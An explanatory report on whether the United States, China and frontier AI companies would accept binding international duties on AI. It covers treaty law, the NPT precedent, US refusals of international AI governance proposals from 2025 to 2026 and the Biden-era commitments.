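# What the United States, China and frontier AI companies say about binding international duties on themselves

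## What would it mean for a country or a company to be bound?

Governments and companies have discussed international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) for several years and have mostly produced principles, declarations and promises. It is much less clear whether the United States and China, the two countries that lead the field, would accept rules they could not drop at will. The same is true of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached.

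On 22 September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, the Chinese state agency Xinhua reported in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day the heads of two American frontier developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for global cooperation on AI safety standards. ABC News, in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), described the executives as at odds with Trump. They plainly differed in tone, but it is harder to tell whether they disagreed in substance, because an executive can call for cooperation without proposing any duty for his own company, and a president who rejects a global regulator can still sign a narrower agreement with a rival.

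### From a speech to a treaty

A government or a company can commit itself in at least six ways. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, judged by how hard each is to abandon.

| Form | What happens | What it takes to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | A leader or an executive states a position in public | A different speech |
| Company promise | A company publishes a voluntary commitment about its own conduct | A revised policy |
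| Political declaration | Governments endorse a joint text without creating legal duties | Nothing formal, though it may be embarrassing |
| Bilateral understanding | Two governments settle an arrangement between themselves | Depends on whether both meant it as law |
| Domestic law | A country obliges the people and companies under its jurisdiction | Repeal or amendment by the same country |
| Treaty in force | States owe each other duties under international law | Withdrawal on the treaty's terms, or a breach of law |

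A binding duty is an obligation under domestic or international law, and breaching it is unlawful. Speeches, company promises and political declarations do not normally create one. Amodei, for example, told the Council that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, but Anthropic itself decides how much is necessary. ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to hold back the most capable AI so that safety work can keep up. Those releases may have been consistent with the promise, but nobody outside the companies had the job of deciding whether they were.

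Political declarations also create no legal duties, even for the leaders who sign them. Shortly before the September speeches, leaders of more than 20 countries signed one urging binding safety measures for advanced AI, but the United States and China did not, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*.

A document's title does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose the word "declaration" because they intend no legal obligation, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong that Britain and China made in 1984 is a treaty. A declaration is binding if the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, which can be hard to establish afterwards. Occasionally a government can bind itself by its own announcement.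 Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal counted as an international engagement although no other state had signed it.

For AI, uncertainty about whether an agreement is legally binding matters most between Washington and Beijing. The two governments had discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. They could set it up through a memorandum of understanding, which needs no ratification, or through a formal treaty. Whether a government that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law depends on whether the two had intended the agreement to be binding.

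The order of the last two rows is debatable. A domestic law enforced by courts and fines constrains a company more than a treaty to which it is not a party. A treaty constrains a government more, because its legislature can repeal a domestic law without other states' consent but cannot cancel the country's obligations to them.

### How a treaty takes effect

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on treaties. It covers written agreements between states under international law, whatever they are called. Suppose a group of governments negotiates such an agreement to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model.

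Signing is the first step in joining a treaty. States can agree that signing alone binds them, but where a treaty requires ratification, a signature does not establish consent to be bound. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* defines such a signature as authenticating the text and expressing a willingness to continue the process. Until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, it also has a limited duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that had signed the computing cap would not yet have to obey it. If that state rushed to complete several oversized training runs before the cap took effect, other signatories might accuse it of breaching this limited duty, though whether it had done so could be disputed.

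A state accepts a treaty's duties by ratifying it. Years can pass between signature and ratification while governments seek approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty requires. A US president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, so a treaty that one president signs can remain unratified through several later presidencies.

Even then, the treaty may not yet be in force. It takes effect when the conditions in its text are met, commonly a fixed number of ratifications, sometimes including those of particular states. From then on, every party must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that does not join has no obligations under the treaty, unless the rule later becomes a custom that all states accept as law. If the computing cap entered into force with a hundred parties but without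 the United States, the American government would have no treaty duty to enforce it against anyone.

Companies cannot sign or ratify treaties. The cap would bind governments, so each government would have to bind its own developers by statute, licence condition or regulator's order. (In some countries a ratified treaty becomes domestic law without a further statute, but only because the national constitution gives it that effect.) The nuclear industry already works this way. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), whose text is in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a state without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all peaceful nuclear activity on its territory, including any reactor that a private utility runs. The utility is not a party to the treaty, so the state must make sure that the utility keeps accounts of its nuclear material and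 admits inspectors.

An executive who says his company wants a treaty is asking for something only governments can deliver. If he says instead that it would accept a particular law, he is making an offer about his own company's conduct, which is easier to hold him to.

### Four questions to ask of any commitment

The form of a commitment does not determine how much it demands, since governments can write vague treaties and companies can make precise promises. To judge how binding a commitment is, we also need to know whom it binds, what they must do or stop doing, who checks, and what happens if they fail.

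Ministers and executives both say things like "we support international cooperation on safe AI" (an invented example), which would not bind anyone. "We" could mean a government, a company or only the speaker, and "support" doesn't oblige any of them to do anything. "Cooperation" could mean an inspection treaty or a yearly conference. "Safe" has no threshold that a model could fail to meet. An inspector would therefore have nothing to check, and there could be no breach to trigger consequences.

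The problem is that almost anyone can say all this sincerely. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports three positions from the September meeting of the Security Council. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, and the United States opposed a global regulatory body. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks. Amodei asked for common testing standards and stronger verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. All three could have said the invented sentence without giving up any part of their positions.

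Here is another invented sentence for comparison: "Each party shall forbid companies on its territory to train a model above the agreed limit and shall admit the agency's inspectors to their data centres; the other parties shall stop selling chips to a party that refuses." Every clause is open to objection, but the sentence makes clear that the duty falls on states, which must impose it on companies. It also specifies what companies must not do, who inspects them, and what happens to a state that refuses.

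Partial answers are still useful. A ban with no inspector can work between parties who trust each other or can watch each other by other means. An inspection with no penalty at least gives the other parties warning. But it is a mistake to credit a speaker with all four answers when he has given only one.

### The nuclear bargain

People who want binding rules for AI often treat the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a precedent. The treaty has been in force since 1970 and distinguishes nuclear-weapon states, which had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, from all other parties. The nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Under Article I, these five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. Under Article II, all other parties promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them,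 and under Article III they accept safeguards, a system of declarations and inspections. In return, Article IV protects every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with the treaty. It was founded in 1957, before the treaty, and its job also includes promoting peaceful nuclear technology, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. Liou's *Legally bound* describes the procedure. A non-nuclear-weapon state concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency and declares all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and inspectors verify that none of it has gone into weapons.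 An additional protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, gives inspectors short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site and lets them take environmental samples. States can decline the protocol, and by September 2022, 135 of the 181 states with comprehensive agreements had it in force. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

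The IAEA has little power to punish. It describes its safeguards as an early warning and a trigger for responses by others. In 1991, after uncovering Iraq's secret weapons programme, it reported the country to the UN Security Council (US Department of Energy, 2021). The five nuclear-weapon states are also the five Council members with a veto, so what happens after such a report depends heavily on them. Inspectors also cannot force their way in. Iran is a party to the NPT, but by May 2026 it had still not let them into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

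For states without nuclear weapons, the treaty is firm about who is bound, what they must do and who checks, but weaker on the consequences of a breach. The five nuclear-weapon states got easier terms. Article I imposes a real prohibition on them, but Article VI requires them only to negotiate, with no deadline, inspectorate or stated penalty. They also need not accept safeguards, though each has volunteered some facilities.

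Other parties have complained about this imbalance for decades, and it has probably contributed to the treaty's present trouble. The review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, told AP that the treaty's foundations were cracking and blamed inaction and intransigence by the major powers. The immediate disputes, however, were over the Iranian nuclear programme in 2026 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine at the previous conference in 2022. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the bargain. Even so, the NPT has 191 parties, and only a handful of states have nuclear weapons.

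The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could perhaps have required a little more of the five nuclear-weapon states. But it could not enter into force until the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it, and any amendment requires the approval of every nuclear-weapon state that is a party. France and China, which also had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, so a treaty of this kind can survive the absence of some of the states that have the weapons. It is hard to see how it could have survived if either superpower had stayed out. The United States and China are in a comparable position in AI, so what they will accept for themselves matters more than what they recommend to everyone else.

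Private companies have built most AI technology, unlike nuclear technology. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American parent company, makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, while Microsoft develops models and runs many of the data centres that AI companies use. Nvidia designs most of the chips that American developers use for training, so limits on chip sales directly affect it. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

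Almost all frontier AI companies answer mainly to either the US or the Chinese government. Congress could limit the American companies, and the Chinese authorities could limit theirs, without an agreement between the two countries. A treaty would add a promise from each government to the other to impose such limits, and some way to check whether it has.

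## What has the United States refused since 2025, and why?

Between February 2025 and November 2026, American officials declined to sign, voted against or denounced a series of proposals for governing AI internationally. Hardly any would have created a binding duty for the United States, so it must have had some other objection to most of them, or expected them to lead to something stronger.

Official US statements tend to mix three separate objections. The first is to binding rules, on the ground that the United States should not owe other states any duty on AI that it cannot later drop. The second is to giving the United Nations and other multilateral bodies any say over AI, even as advisers. The third is to regulation itself, whichever government imposes it. A government can hold any of these views without the others. For example, it could regulate its own companies strictly while refusing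 every treaty.

The table lists the objection that seems to have mattered most in each refusal. This is a judgement, because the speakers rarely separated their objections. The table omits the New Delhi summit of February 2026, where the United States endorsed the declaration.

| When and where | What Washington turned down | Would it have bound the United States? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
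| Paris, February 2025 | A summit declaration | No | Regulation |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Rules and codes proposed by international bodies | Mostly not | Regulation, and Chinese influence |
| UN Security Council, September 2025 | Global governance of AI | Some speakers wanted binding rules | Multilateral bodies |
| UN General Assembly, February 2026 | A scientific panel | No | Multilateral bodies |
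| Washington, June 2026 | Governance through the UN or a body China proposed | No specific text | Multilateral bodies |
| UN General Assembly, September 2026 | A "globalist scheme" to control AI | No specific text | Multilateral bodies and regulation |
| APEC, November 2026 | "Any form of globalist regulation" | No specific text | Multilateral bodies and regulation |

### The Paris declaration

The AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 followed government summits at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul. It produced a political declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories. The signatories set out six priorities, including wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration and making AI sustainable "for people and the planet". They also announced a platform for public-interest AI projects, an observatory on AI's energy use and a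 network of observatories on its effects on jobs.

Very little of this concerned limits on AI. On safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. On governance, they repeated an earlier promise to set up two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel. Signing would not have required any government to restrict a developer, admit an inspector or face a penalty.

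Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the Paris summit declaration, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

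Vice President J.D. Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit is the best guide to the American reasons for refusing. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Madhani and Adamson's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported that he warned "excessive regulation" would kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that he said the administration was troubled that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws". The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", and he thought the winners would be those who built power plants and chip factories.

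*Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists four aims in the speech: keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making sure AI benefits workers. None of them concerns treaties. Vance accepted that AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI for surveillance and propaganda, and promised to block such efforts "full stop", according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*.

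Vance was therefore objecting mainly to regulation, especially in Europe. The declaration contained no binding international duties for him to argue against. The administration may also have disliked the declaration's references to sustainability, inclusion and gender equality, but this is an inference from its campaign against ideological bias.

### The AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance" in AI. One of its three pillars, international diplomacy and security, includes the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies".

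The White House complained that international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct with "cultural agendas that do not align with American values" (quoted in Tech Policy Press). It also alleged Chinese interference in the rules that the UN and others had proposed, according to Just Security. These objections concern what the rules contained and who had shaped them, so neither would apply to international rules that the administration liked and China had not influenced.

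The White House did not propose leaving these bodies either. It recommended using the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting organisations to argue for "international AI governance approaches" that would encourage new technology, fit American values and limit the sway of authoritarian governments. This is hard to reconcile with officials' flat rejection of global governance two months later. Perhaps the administration wanted to influence standards but not to give an international organisation authority over AI. Tech Policy Press judged the administration's attitude to such bodies to be often inconsistent.

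The plan also has headings on evaluating the national security risks of frontier models and on investing in biosecurity. The administration evidently thought that some dangers from AI deserved government attention, but only from the US government.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the two bodies that the Paris signatories had promised, neither of which can bind governments or companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss subjects such as safe development and gaps in capability between countries, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

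The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, though it could have objected. On the same day, it called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. China backed the AI resolution through the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries whose spokesman urged all delegations to support it.

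The American position was much harder by 24 September, when the Security Council debated AI. The debate was one of the few times anyone proposed binding rules directly to American officials, although only in speeches. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025) contains the transcript. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a legally binding ban, within a year, on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and for "coherent global regulatory frameworks". Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework and independent auditing of AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Council that countries that did not trust each other would need agreements they could verify, and that researchers were working on hardware and software to verify them.

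Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the United States argued that the UN was the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies, and said it would work with like-minded nations instead.

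Kratsios directed his words at international bodies, so taken literally they would not rule out an agreement in which a few governments accepted duties towards each other and checked compliance themselves. He may well have opposed such an agreement too, but he gave no reason for opposing it. Axios (2025) pointed out a practical drawback of the American position: if AI caused a disaster, the United States might not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with it.

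The day before the Council met, President Trump told the General Assembly about an AI-powered verification system, still in development, that could offer some protection from advanced weapons, according to The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals* (2025). He wanted to use it to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate, and hoped that the UN could "play a constructive role", as dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations* recounts. The proposal would not have limited AI development, but it suggests that his administration was not opposed in principle to binding treaties, verification or a UN role in security technology.

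### The vote against the scientists

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, and this time the United States demanded a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but suspected that the Russian nominee had close ties to state institutions. China voted in favour, as did Russia and America's European and Asian allies, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. The Chinese representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries with less AI capability) as a "core issue".

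The American representative cited sovereignty and called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

The panel summarises research and cannot regulate anyone, so the American objection makes more sense as a worry that governments could later cite its findings as grounds for rules. That worry isn't absurd, but it is a reason to oppose the later rules, and it doesn't explain why the United States allowed the panel to be created and then opposed it six months later. The representative said that her government objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which might mean that it would have accepted a different membership or mandate.

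In this case, the United States objected to the UN having a role in AI, but it was not refusing every form of UN oversight. At the same meeting, the Assembly, without a vote, appointed an American to the Joint Inspection Unit, which investigates how UN agencies are run.

### Why did Washington sign in New Delhi?

On 20 February 2026, Kratsios told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris meeting, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He explains his reasons in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026).

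He accused international forums, and the UN's Global Dialogue in particular, of maintaining an atmosphere of fear. In his account, fear had already kept nuclear power from becoming a foundation for abundance, and could do the same to AI. He thought a focus on "speculative risks" would entrench the leading companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also argued that centralised control in the name of safety would increase the danger of tyranny, and concluded that AI governance should be local because it concerns the needs of particular people.

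Kratsios told the other governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". This would rule out nearly every possible agreement, because critics can call a declaration without legal force symbolic and a treaty with inspectors a sacrifice of self-determination. His remark is the closest that any of these official statements comes to an argument against binding duties in particular, but he did not develop it. States give up some freedom of action in every treaty they join, usually because they want other states to give up the same freedom. Kratsios did not discuss whether such an exchange might be worthwhile for AI.

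The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsers, including the United States, China and Britain, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Fortune (2026) had earlier counted 88 countries and organisations. Brookings considered the American endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris.

Neither declaration was legally binding, so legal force does not explain the change. But the texts differ in ways that match the administration's complaints. The word "voluntary" appears once in the Paris declaration, in a reference to the earlier summits, and ten times in the New Delhi text, where it describes almost every initiative and even the measures expected from industry. The New Delhi signatories also promised to respect national sovereignty and called for policy frameworks "that enable innovation".

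The New Delhi text's omissions are probably more important. In Paris the signatories committed to the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, and acknowledged work by UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. The New Delhi text refers only to "existing international and other initiatives", although the General Assembly had appointed the UN panel that same month. It does not contain the words "governance" or "safety". It also omits the Paris language on human rights, gender equality and market concentration, and replaces the commitment to sustainable AI with an interest in energy efficiency.

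So the United States could sign in New Delhi without supporting any UN body or endorsing the idea that AI needs international governance. That fits an objection to multilateral bodies much better than an objection to binding rules.

The wording may not be the whole explanation. The United States also wanted an agreement with India, the host, and during the summit the two countries signed an AI Opportunity Partnership that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship", according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Turning down India's declaration in the same week would have been awkward. Britain had refused the Paris text for being too vague on governance but signed the New Delhi text, which did not mention governance at all, so for Britain, at least, something besides the wording must have changed.

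### From "opportunity" to "globalist regulation"

On 25 June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, unveiled the administration's own Declaration on AI Opportunity at the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind chips and AI. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to "digital sovereignty", by which he meant a country trying to build and control every layer of its own technology. Under innovation sovereignty, a country would specialise and contribute to new breakthroughs alongside trusted partners.

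Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said more bluntly that he wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN and in the "so-called World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation", a body China had proposed. He said more than 20 countries supported the American initiative. In his reported remarks, Landau clearly objected to multilateral bodies, but he cannot have objected to every group of states, since he was speaking at a summit of one such group. He objected to forums open to everyone or organised by Beijing.

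Reports do not show either man describing any duty, inspector or penalty in the declaration. It does not appear to require more of its supporters than the AI proposals that the United States had criticised as symbolic.

The best-known refusal is Trump's speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Earlier that day, Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging safety risks and had proposed a multilateral framework for managing them. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, who spoke before Trump in the debate, wanted regulation of AI and the large technology companies. Several American AI executives had recently asked for a coordinated slowdown. These were very different requests. Countries could share information about a dangerous model, for instance, without slowing anyone down.

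Trump answered them all by rejecting a "globalist scheme". Xinhua reported that he said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) reported that he also promised to keep racing for undisputed leadership of the technology. The reason Trump gave, economic growth, is an argument against regulation in general, while "globalist" is a complaint about who would regulate. He did not say whether he would accept a rule to which only one of these objections applied, such as a light duty to report accidents to a UN office.

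Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, thought the speech left the administration isolated, and contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position. The vote on the scientific panel supports her view on the UN question, but it is weaker evidence that the administration is isolated on regulation, since more than 20 countries had reportedly joined the American declaration in June.

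On 19 November Trump repeated the refusal at an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen. According to Daily Sabah, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. A day earlier, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had told the meeting that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that frameworks were overdue. As in September, Trump was rejecting the idea of global regulation, with no specific text under consideration.

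Although the second half of his sentence sounds like a rejection of any control, including American control, Trump said in the same remarks that "we have to be very careful" in managing the bad elements of AI, which he called "almost completely good". Later that day he was due to discuss with Xi a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, so he apparently did not count a direct arrangement with China as "globalist regulation". *Daily Sabah* also attributes his repeated refusals to a concern that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. That concern would apply mainly to rules that China escaped or broke, and less to rules that bound both countries and that each could check.

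### What the administration offers instead

The administration accepts that AI needs some rules. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that regulatory and other policy frameworks were necessary to earn public trust. He said the administration was supporting legislators working on a national framework to protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers. He preferred rules for particular uses and sectors, adapted from existing ones, so that companies could predict what the law would require. His tone was much milder than Vance's in Paris or Trump's in Shenzhen.

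Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Prosecutors can act against a company that breaks an existing law, with real consequences for the company, but they cannot enforce a limit that no law contains. For example, if no statute forbids training a model above some level of capability, training one is not an offence. Domestic enforcement, like any domestic law, also gives other countries no lasting assurance.

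The administration leaves much of the rest to the companies, as in the voluntary accord that six of them signed at the White House in September 2026.

The United States offers other countries trade. In the Action Plan, the White House proposed turning the American lead in chips, data centres and models into "an enduring global alliance". In New Delhi, Kratsios said that under the American AI Exports Program, American companies would build AI infrastructure that the buyer would own and control. A National Champions Initiative would connect partner countries' own technology companies to American systems. Several American agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay, and a Tech Corps modelled on the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help put the systems to use. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)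 presented these plans as pursuing "real AI sovereignty" in place of global governance.

Some of what the United States offers could be valuable, especially to countries that lack the money or skills to use AI. It would also give buyers some control over systems on their own territory. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (Chatham House, 2025) makes the obvious criticism in its title. A country that owns an American-built data centre can decide what runs there, but it gains no right to inspect the Californian laboratory that trained the model, and no promise about what that laboratory will train next.

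## How settled is the American refusal?

Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a government that wants binding rules for AI might wait for the next president. Judging by Joe Biden's administration, waiting could well bring a friendlier tone and more American signatures. A binding duty is much less certain, because Biden's officials never accepted an international duty that limited what American companies could train.

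### What Biden's officials signed

In November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first government summit on AI safety. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", promised to study the risks together, and encouraged developers to be open about how they measured and reduced those risks. The declaration was political, not legally binding, so an American developer could have ignored it without breaking any law.

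In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. Two years later the United States voted against the Assembly's list of scientists, so its attitude to the UN has changed. But the 2024 resolution did not cover military AI, and it only encouraged governments and companies to act.

The third text is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

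Article 3 of the convention excludes most of what matters for frontier development. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion would usually cover a company's training of a new model in its own data centre.

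Each party can also choose whether to apply the convention's main obligations to private companies or deal with the risks through other appropriate measures. Norway chose the obligations, the EU said it would apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States has not declared a choice and does not have to before it ratifies.

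The convention is not in force. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so at least three Council members still have to ratify. Until then the United States has only a signatory's limited duty not to defeat the convention's purpose.

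None of the three texts bound American frontier development, and neither did Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear weapons. Biden came closer with a domestic order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Perhaps Biden's officials would have gone further with more time. The models of 2024 were far weaker than those of 2026, and there was less pressure to limit them. Still, the record shows only that the hostility to UN bodies comes largely from the present administration, and that American developers were under no binding international limits before it took office either.

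### The biological weapons offer

Trump has made one offer that seems to point the other way. At the General Assembly in September 2025, he announced an AI system for enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that this surprised specialists because the United States had refused to support a verification proposal for the convention in 2001, after years of negotiation, and American officials had been lukewarm about binding verification ever since. Russia, which has often obstructed work on the convention, called Trump's idea "brilliant".

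The system would have checked on biological weapons, not on AI. Its scope is otherwise unclear because neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject.

At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in the forms they exchange under the convention, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect biological incidents early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said that it might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but when he discussed verification itself at the end, he did not mention AI. The American delegation submitted no working paper on the idea to that month's talks.

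Software alone could not have verified compliance anyway. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI can help the parties collect and compare information, but can't create a verification regime they have not agreed to. The same equipment can make medicines or weapons, so inspectors would probably need the right to enter laboratories and ask questions.

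The parties kept negotiating in 2026, and the United States was cautious. In February it proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require countries to destroy existing stocks or convert them to peaceful use. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had also raised objections in recent sessions.

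By the end of August the delegates had provisionally agreed on almost all the text on verification. If they adopt it at their last session, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, a conference in 2027 would then set up a further working group on compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) does not list an AI verification system among the open issues.

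So the offer is weak evidence that Washington would accept verification for AI. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it would give up relatively little by checking that others have done the same. It would have to accept limits on frontier AI, which it still wants to build.

### How could the United States bind itself?

A president who wanted a binding agreement on AI would have three main routes under American law. An agreement made through any of them can be equally binding under international law.

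| Route | Who must agree at home | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | In practice alone, following the treaty's withdrawal terms |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities in both houses of Congress | Probably alone, though lawyers dispute this; any law that Congress passed stays until Congress repeals it |
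| Sole executive agreement | The president | Alone |

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. A congressional-executive agreement is easier to pass, and the United States used one for arms control in 1972, when Congress approved an interim agreement with the Soviet Union that froze the number of missile launchers on each side. An agreement with China on AI could take the same route.

A sole executive agreement is quickest, but it lets the president promise only what he already has the power to do. He could promise to tell Beijing about serious AI incidents his government learned of, but making it a crime to train a model above some agreed size would take a law.

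None of these routes would bind the United States permanently. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking Congress, thirty years after the Senate had approved it. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another president's withdrawal from a treaty without deciding whether he had needed Congress's consent. Congress has since forbidden presidents to leave NATO without its approval. It could try to restrict withdrawal from an AI treaty in the same way, though a president might challenge such a law in court.

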